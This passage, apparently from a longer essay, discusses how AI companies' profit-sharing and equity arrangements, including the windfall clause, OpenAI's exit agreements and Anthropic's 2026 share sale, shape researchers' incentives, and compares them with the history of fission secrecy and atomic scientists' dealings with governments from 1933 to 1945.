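A company can try to settle who gets its profits before it earns them. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. Profits are measured as a share of world output, and higher bands are charged at higher rates, as with income tax. In the report's illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that.

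If world output is roughly $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in annual profit would pay nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or a little over a tenth of its profit. A company might sign because it would owe nothing if it earned less than $100 billion, so the promise costs little today. Signing could also earn it goodwill from its staff and the public and make governments less hostile.

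OpenAI's profit cap had a similar purpose, but the company replaced it after six years, long before any windfall arrived. The non-profit had been entitled to everything above the cap. It instead received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund and says that about 20 per cent in all will go to the public good, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The company had not yet settled who would benefit or how the fund would work, and the AI critic Gary Marcus accused it of "playing games".

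None of these schemes changes who controls the technology. A researcher who dislikes the thought of her employer becoming immensely rich might hand over her work more willingly if the employer had signed a windfall clause, but the clause would not reassure a researcher who worries about the employer's power.

### What leavers gave up

OpenAI's exit agreements show how much an employer can get by threatening to take money back. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, refused to sign, though he believed this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

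Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had made his choice believing he would lose it. His case shows that a researcher will sometimes give up a fortune on principle. But the arrangement had stayed secret until then, which suggests that most people who left did not make the same choice.

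Jacob Coxon gave up less. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that he had left Anthropic without his equity. He had been there four months, and shares start to vest only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives", though he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he still owns equity in OpenAI. Waiting two more months would have made him richer, but he was not risking his whole fortune by leaving.

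### Offers and refusals in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire a leading AI team by offering very high pay. Sam Altman claimed it was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch later joined Meta, in October.

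Anthropic would not match such offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in Anthropic's mission, and that some of his staff would not speak to Mark Zuckerberg. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports both remarks, and also that at least two Anthropic engineers appear to have left for Meta. It cites research by the investment firm SignalFire showing that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

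The retention figures cannot show how people responded to Meta's largest offers, because SignalFire published them in May, before Meta made most of those offers. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, was the source of another widely shared claim, that Meta was losing people to rivals despite paying more than $2 million a year. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* repeats the claim and assumes that Anthropic was paying at least as well.

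Staying at Anthropic also turned out to pay very well. The company was worth $61.5 billion at the time of its May 2025 buyback and about $1.5 trillion when it went public eighteen months later, roughly 24 times as much. Each existing share gained somewhat less because the company had issued new ones. An employee who turned down Meta's money may have believed in the mission or expected the shares to rise, and many probably did both. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private shares, said very few people had left Anthropic and staff understood what they would give up by going, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

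### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and a private share sale brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, up 17 per cent. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the offer price.

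At $83 a share, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two estimates of how evenly they shared it. Benson's firm, Hill, estimates that about 5,100 of them held more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra, which counts only vested equity and uses a slightly lower company valuation, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Either way, many of the people who build Anthropic's models no longer need a salary.

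Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge is voluntary and they can revoke it. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, by the Forbes estimates in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), so each would keep around $4 billion. Someone that rich could personally use very little of the rest. The pledges are good evidence that money motivates people less once they are very rich.

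The founders are keeping control through a special class of stock that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company issues. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, citing Fortune, explains that a founder can give away 98 per cent of his or her ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. The founders have promised away much of their wealth, which growth can multiply, while keeping control of the company, which is in fixed supply.

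Employees can make a similar exchange on a smaller scale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi describes another class of stock that gives staff votes on certain matters but no share of the profits. Staff receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that Anthropic created to choose a majority of its board. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company contributes three shares for every one they pledge.

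Anthropic itself still needs a great deal of money. It is contractually committed to spend about $250 billion on computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. In June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and said that the sale had strengthened its position. More cash does make it easier to turn down a customer, but the computing bills run for years, and Anthropic can pay them only if it keeps making sales or finding investors.

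Its staff have a shorter wait. Those who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day and can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its results for 2026, but many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring of 2027. Until then, a dispute that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost them about $23 billion together, so several thousand employees have a reason to talk a colleague out of starting one. After they sell, they will have enough money to refuse almost anything.

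## Fission research from 1933 to 1941: why physicists went to governments

In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard led an effort to keep fission research out of the journals because he wanted to stop Germany from getting the atomic bomb first. When that failed, he led the effort to tell the American government about the bomb later that year. Some of the same physicists took part in both. Those who went to the government did not do it for money, and they asked for hardly any.

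### A patent for the navy

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, fled from Germany to England in 1933. That September, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to use the energy of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) explains that he had good reason to say so. When his colleagues fired particles at a target, only a tiny fraction hit a nucleus, so the experiment used far more energy than it released.

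Szilard realised that a nuclear reaction could keep itself going if some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and those two neutrons could strike two more nuclei and release four. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, but in 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction.

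Publishing Szilard's patent would have revealed his idea to everyone. In Britain he could keep it secret only by assigning it to the armed forces, so he offered it to the War Office, which saw no need for secrecy, and then to the Admiralty, which accepted it in 1936. The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes Szilard's warning that the idea might lead to explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

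In 1935 he also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for profit.

Szilard gave up looking for the right element, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported experiments in which neutrons had split uranium into lighter elements. When Szilard heard about this process, called fission, in January, he cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

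### Two ideas of caution

Szilard, by then in New York, needed to find out whether fission releases neutrons, and he wanted to keep the answer from Germany. He asked for help from Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a ten per cent chance of dying is not remote.

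Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction until there was better reason to expect one, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would work and taking precautions. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard as saying that the two rarely disagreed about science but always disagreed about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war".

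Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris that was likely to do the same experiment. In his letter of 2 February 1939, he said that fission might make bombs possible and that these would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He did not ask Joliot to promise anything, but said he would send a cable if the physicists in New York agreed on any restriction. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work without mentioning secrecy, which gave the French good reason to expect that he would publish. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group announced in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

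### The agreement of spring 1939

Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Fermi's group found them by another method. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish.

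After learning of the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of those neutrons causes another fission, so a physicist who knew the number would have a much better idea of whether a bomb or a reactor could work. Szilard also thought that continued silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs.

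On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of Joliot's colleague Hans Halban, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to the journals as usual, so that each would have a dated claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

The plan to withhold papers still needed Joliot, but many of the others whose cooperation mattered had agreed or were about to. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In Washington, a group at the Carnegie Institution agreed to withhold its future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, could put any other American author in touch with Szilard's group. Niels Bohr doubted that physicists could hide anything important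 from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

### Joliot's refusal

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had read in an American news release that the Carnegie group had already announced the discovery of neutrons from fission. That group had found only a few late neutrons from the radioactive fragments, too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Szilard explained the difference, but Joliot replied that he would publish anyway, and on 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission.

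Weart reconstructs several other reasons from the group's later recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, and they might have had trouble raising money for it if someone else published first. They also doubted that so many laboratories would keep an unprecedented promise, particularly when only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group seemed to be urging it. Even if everyone kept the promise, they thought, copies of the papers would probably reach Germany.

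The French were largely mistaken to fear losing the race. Like Fermi, they assumed that laboratories everywhere were making the same measurement, but Weart found only one other group doing so, at Columbia. A promise from Fermi himself might have reassured them, but he had not written one.

The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* printed before all the Americans had joined. Weart's account is better supported because he had the cables. In both versions, though, Joliot thought the Americans had already broken ranks.

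The French also considered a weapon, and in May 1939 they applied for a patent on a bomb, although they thought one was many years away. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) judge some of the ideas in the application entirely valid, including keeping the explosive in separate pieces until detonation.

At Columbia the decision fell to George Pegram, the head of physics, who chose to publish. Pegram later told Szilard that one reason was a report from Rabi, who had found that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois already knew the results and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and had sworn him to secrecy.

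The French paper estimating three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. The physicist Georg Joos had written to the German education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April and set out to obtain all the uranium in Germany. In London, the physicist George Thomson read the French paper and warned the British government, which was asking about Belgian uranium by 26 April.

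Weart thinks that Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". It might have delayed the German programme by some months, but it would have delayed the British one too. A longer delay seems unlikely, because German physicists could have done the experiment themselves. One of them, Siegfried Flügge of Hahn's institute, also published an article in June calculating that a large enough mass of uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, as "an exceedingly violent explosion".

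### Looking for a sponsor

The physicists had first approached the American government in March 1939, while they were still arguing about publication. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, said the matter was too serious for them to handle alone, and Pegram arranged for Fermi to brief the navy. The officers asked Fermi to keep them informed. Afterwards, one of the navy's advisers telephoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

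By July Szilard had worked out that uranium combined with graphite was a promising way to sustain a chain reaction. He and Wigner began to worry about the large uranium deposits in the Belgian Congo. They visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, hoping he would warn Belgium not to sell the ore to Germany. They were still trying to withhold something, though now it was a raw material. Wigner thought they should consult the State Department before writing to a foreign government. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, told Szilard to go to the White House instead.

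Szilard drafted the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August. In it, Einstein warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aeroplane. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. He suggested only that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, help secure uranium ore and look for private money. Szilard wanted official approval so that he could raise funds from foundations, and he had not yet decided whether industry or the government should develop the chain reaction.

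In October, Szilard asked the company Union Carbide to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, which he would return undamaged. The research director refused, saying that he was a gambling man but Szilard was asking him to gamble with the shareholders' money.

Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army colonel lectured the physicists on how morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that in that case the army might not need such a large budget. The colonel told Wigner he could have his money. The committee provided $6,000, which arrived the following year. Szilard recalled that from June 1939 until the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

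So Szilard tried to make the government accept his work by threatening to publish it. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing how uranium and graphite might sustain a chain reaction, and asked the editor to delay publication. Einstein then wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear unless someone stopped it, and Sachs passed the letter to Roosevelt. The committee met again in April, but when Szilard asked it to impose secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

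The government trusted the physicists less than they trusted it. Briggs at first wanted to leave Szilard and Fermi out of the April meeting because the subject was secret. In June he dissolved a technical committee that included them, explaining that if the project failed, Congress might ask why he had taken expensive advice from people who were not long-standing American citizens. Columbia received a $40,000 contract that November. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects costing about $300,000 in all, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

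### Frisch and Peierls

In Britain, two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, made a far stronger case for a bomb. Frisch had helped to explain fission, and Peierls had published a paper on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Fission releases neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape only through its surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes.

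Physicists had been thinking about bombs that used tons of natural uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that fissions most readily, and few people had seriously considered separating out a useful quantity of it. At Birmingham in the spring of 1940, Frisch and Peierls considered how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need and estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is nearer 50 kilograms, which an aeroplane could still carry.

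Frisch and Peierls set out the result in a short memorandum to the British government. They expected such a bomb to kill many civilians through radiation and thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But the physics was already in print, so Germany might be building one, and no shelter would protect people against it. They argued that the only effective reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon, so Britain should start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

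A British committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, visited the United States that summer and urged the Americans to act. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt, and on 9 October the president agreed to expand the programme. The British calculation seems to have done more to launch the American project than Einstein's letter, which had led to two years of small grants.

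### The silence of 1940

Meanwhile American physicists had achieved the secrecy Szilard wanted, at first by withholding individual papers. Szilard held back his own reactor paper and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis, which was already in proof. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also fission. This was plutonium, which later provided the easiest route to a bomb. Turner delayed the paper at Szilard's request.

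In June, however, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, without realizing its connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The French publication had ended the agreement in 1939, but the Berkeley paper helped to strengthen it.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications when he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His subcommittee read the papers, approved the harmless ones for publication and sent the rest only to a limited number of researchers. He told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks he controlled what American journals printed about fission.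 The arrangement was voluntary and was still nominally in force in June 1945.

Breit needed fewer people to agree than Szilard had. Szilard's 1939 plan to withhold fission papers depended on laboratories in four countries, and Joliot's group could defeat it alone. By the summer of 1940, scientists in Britain and France had stopped publishing military research because of the war, and Germany had conquered France, so Breit needed only the Americans. He could reach nearly all of them through a few journal editors, who would not lose credit for a discovery by delaying someone else's paper.

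Like Breit's plan, the 1939 plan had offered to date withheld manuscripts so that physicists would keep the credit for being first. But they had to trust Szilard's informal group, whereas Breit could write on behalf of a national scientific body. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists for the papers they gave up, since they had not yet made their names. The war was probably the main reason physicists accepted Breit's plan. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed it six months earlier.

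The temptation to break the agreement soon faded, because most of the physicists who might have written about fission took war jobs. The committee was soon receiving almost no papers.

### The graphite measurement

The best-known result the Americans withheld was about graphite. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that the carbon in graphite absorbs very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed when Pegram asked him to withhold it.

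In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. Their main source was a plant in Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly attacked. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account, that Bothe's error forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

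Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, think that Bothe was largely right about the graphite he had. Both sides measured how far neutrons spread through a block before the carbon absorbed them, and then used the formula

absorption = 1/(3 × *N*² × *s* × *L*²),

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, *s* measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and *L* is the distance they spread. Both used a value of *s* that was about a fifth too low, so their figures for absorption came out too high. Park and colleagues recalculated them with modern data:

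| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |
| German graphite (Siemens) | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Least pure American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Purest American graphite | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite for a reactor. American manufacturers made their graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke. Siemens imported this coke until January 1940 and then had to use worse supplies. Hotter furnaces would have removed many other impurities but left the boron.

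Bothe mistakenly blamed the carbon instead of the boron. If the Americans had published their figure, he would have known that pure carbon worked and might have looked for a better sample. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron a few months later without American help, and the German army still preferred heavy water. I think American secrecy denied Germany a useful clue, but the clue would not have given Germany the coke it needed to make pure carbon.

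Turner's idea about plutonium was no easier to contain. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out in a secret report that a reactor could produce a new explosive element.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and another Soviet physicist discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them, and Flerov was puzzled that nobody abroad responded. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he looked through foreign journals in the university library and found no new papers on fission, even from the leading researchers. He concluded that the Americans were secretly building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

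Stalin approved a small project that autumn. His spies had been sending reports on the British bomb research since 1941, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive. But Flerov had drawn the right conclusion from the absence of fission papers in the journals. Breit's committee could keep physicists' findings secret, but others could easily notice that they had all stopped publishing on the most exciting subject in their field. A steady supply of unimportant papers on fission might have helped conceal this, though physicists would have needed time to write them.

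### How fear made transfer look cautious

Szilard's fear of Germany led him both to keep quiet and to help the government. While he thought Germany might not find out how to make a bomb, the cautious course was to say nothing. Once the French had published and German physicists were discussing explosions in print, his silence could no longer keep the idea from Germany. It could only leave other countries without a bomb, so helping the American government began to look like the cautious course.

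His reasoning can be put as a simple bet. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a probability *p* that Germany is building a bomb. If it is and she does nothing, the loss is *L*. If it is not and she helps to create a weapon that nobody else was making, the harm is *H*. Going to the government is the better bet if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

If a German monopoly would be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary bomb, a one per cent chance of that monopoly is enough to justify building the bomb. The physicists therefore did not need good evidence of a German project, and only almost conclusive evidence against one would have changed their minds. But the calculation assumes that an American bomb would prevent the loss from a German monopoly. It is also easy to underestimate *H*, the harm of an unnecessary bomb, because the weapon would still exist after Germany's defeat.

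The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow reached the same conclusion in a magazine editorial just before the war. He did not trust anyone with such a weapon, but he saw "no ethical problem" in making it. He argued that every large laboratory would get the same results and that America had to succeed before Germany did. This is the strongest form of the argument from replaceability, because the replacements would be Hitler's scientists.

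Some physicists did not want to work on a bomb. According to Badash and colleagues, Joseph Platt turned down bomb work and chose radar instead, because he thought a huge bomb was a perversion of a great intellectual achievement. Volney Wilson, in Chicago, asked to stop after doing some calculations on chain reactions, but he changed his mind after the attack on Pearl Harbor and eventually went to Los Alamos. The project found other people to do the work of those who stayed away.

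### Whether Germany was racing

The fear had some basis in 1939. When war broke out, Germany was the only country with a military office devoted entirely to fission. In April 1940 Briggs's committee heard that much of a leading research institute in Berlin had switched to uranium research. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an all-out effort by about mid-1940, although they think the chance of success was small.

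Germany never made a large-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard that a bomb would take years and put resources into rockets instead. The Germans spent roughly 10 million marks on uranium research during the war, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. Alsos, the American army unit that searched for a German bomb, captured the scientists and about four hundred secret reports but found no trace of a bomb.

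Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, although the Nazi state never made the huge industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never understood the workings of a bomb as well as Frisch and Peierls did, and never gave the government a basis for deciding to build one. Whichever view is right, the Americans were far ahead of anyone else.

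In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield uses this history as a warning. He argues that the scientists raced against a rival that was not racing, and that without them the bomb might have arrived a decade later. Stalin might have been dead by then, which could have improved the chances of international control, and the Soviet Union would have had no American project to spy on.

His second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American analysts believed that the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of long-range missiles. Some analysts, including Daniel Ellsberg at the research organisation RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. Belfield fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake by supporting a crash programme against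 a Chinese project that may not exist. He advises them to find out whether they are in a race and not to give up their influence too easily.

The dates weaken Belfield's nuclear example. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 and Roosevelt expanded the American programme in October 1941, but Speer did not decide against a German bomb until June 1942. Even perfect intelligence from Berlin in 1941 would have shown an active programme with able scientists and no final decision, which would have done little to reassure Szilard. Belfield also describes the Einstein letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, though Einstein had asked for little more than a contact in the government. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a shorter 2022 version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concedes that the scientists were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942,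 given what they knew.

Critics make the same point about hindsight, and Belfield replied that he meant only that people should check, not that every race is a mistake. Two striking cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong. Belfield himself mentions errors in the other direction, such as when the Americans failed to expect a Soviet bomb so soon.

His argument applies better to the years after 1942, when the scientists could have learned from better intelligence that Germany was not trying to build a bomb. Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, but that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification for it. That justification no longer held by the end of 1944, yet almost everyone at Los Alamos stayed. The exception was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left once he knew that Germany had no bomb.

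## Atomic scientists under government control, 1942 to 1946

The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos when Rotblat left had worked under the army for two years. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the bomb programme in the summer of 1942. In September the army put Leslie Groves in charge and promoted him to general. Most of the scientists remained civilians on a university payroll. The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory, where Fermi's team built the first reactor, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's staff designed the bomb.

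Some scientists set conditions before they joined. Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory, and Oppenheimer was willing to become a lieutenant colonel. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected that physicists could not argue freely with people who outranked them. The laboratory opened with a civilian staff. Bacher's letter of acceptance also served as his resignation, effective the day the army put the scientists in uniform, which it never did. Rabi kept working on radar and came to Los Alamos only as a consultant.

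### Knowing only one's own job

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what the job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the army enriched uranium, the local newspaper described workers who saw "huge quantities of material going into the plants, but nothing coming out". Gest quotes the article in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* but calls it a myth that only a few leaders understood the project. He was a young chemist at Oak Ridge, and he and his colleagues knew well enough what they were making.

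The rule also kept scientists from discussing politics with one another. In Chicago, the army told the younger staff to meet only in twos and threes, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). They held seminars on the bomb's consequences anyway, but one of them, John Simpson, recalled not knowing that senior colleagues were already discussing the same questions. Los Alamos was freer, because Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow a weekly meeting where the scientific staff could hear about the whole project.

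Szilard complained widely about compartmentalisation. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, would not send it. The next year the government required Szilard to sign over his chain-reaction inventions before it would renew his contract. He received about $15,000, roughly what he had lost by working unpaid at Columbia.

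### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Niels Bohr was the first to try to influence how governments would use the bomb. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about it, so that the three countries could agree on controls before an arms race began. Roosevelt was sympathetic, but Churchill was angry, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, and Einstein wrote to the president asking him to meet Szilard. Einstein's letter was on Roosevelt's desk, unopened, when he died on 12 April. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, the next secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

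In May Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members were officials and science administrators, and they took advice from a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers cites some historians who believe that Truman decided to use it that same day. Compton told his senior staff about the committee on 2 June, but apparently not about its recommendation.

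His briefing prompted seven Chicago scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, to write *The Franck Report* (1945). By later accounts, Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to someone at the highest level if America got the bomb first. The report argued against a surprise attack on Japan, whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, an attack would ruin the chance of agreement, because nobody would trust a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. If they could not, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw that the bomb worked, so America should postpone that moment to increase its lead, which other countries might need eight or ten years to close.

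Franck and his colleagues advised against an early attack without warning, whether or not international agreement was possible. If it was possible, they wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved. If agreement was impossible, even a demonstration might come too early. The argument is strongest in this second case, since it should persuade someone who cares only about American power. But they conceded that without a demonstration the public might not support further work, which would shrink the American lead.

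They also explained that the scientists now reluctant to use the bomb had started the project because they feared Germany would build one first. An army censor inked out the sentence after this explanation and softened their warning against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone".

Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June but, despite Franck's condition, did not see Stimson. Compton left it at an assistant's office with a covering note, in which he complained that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save. Byers points out that the report did mention them, but argued that other considerations might outweigh them.

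The Scientific Panel replied four days later in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), which Oppenheimer wrote on behalf of all four members. He reported that their colleagues were divided. The panel could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political and military problems it raised.

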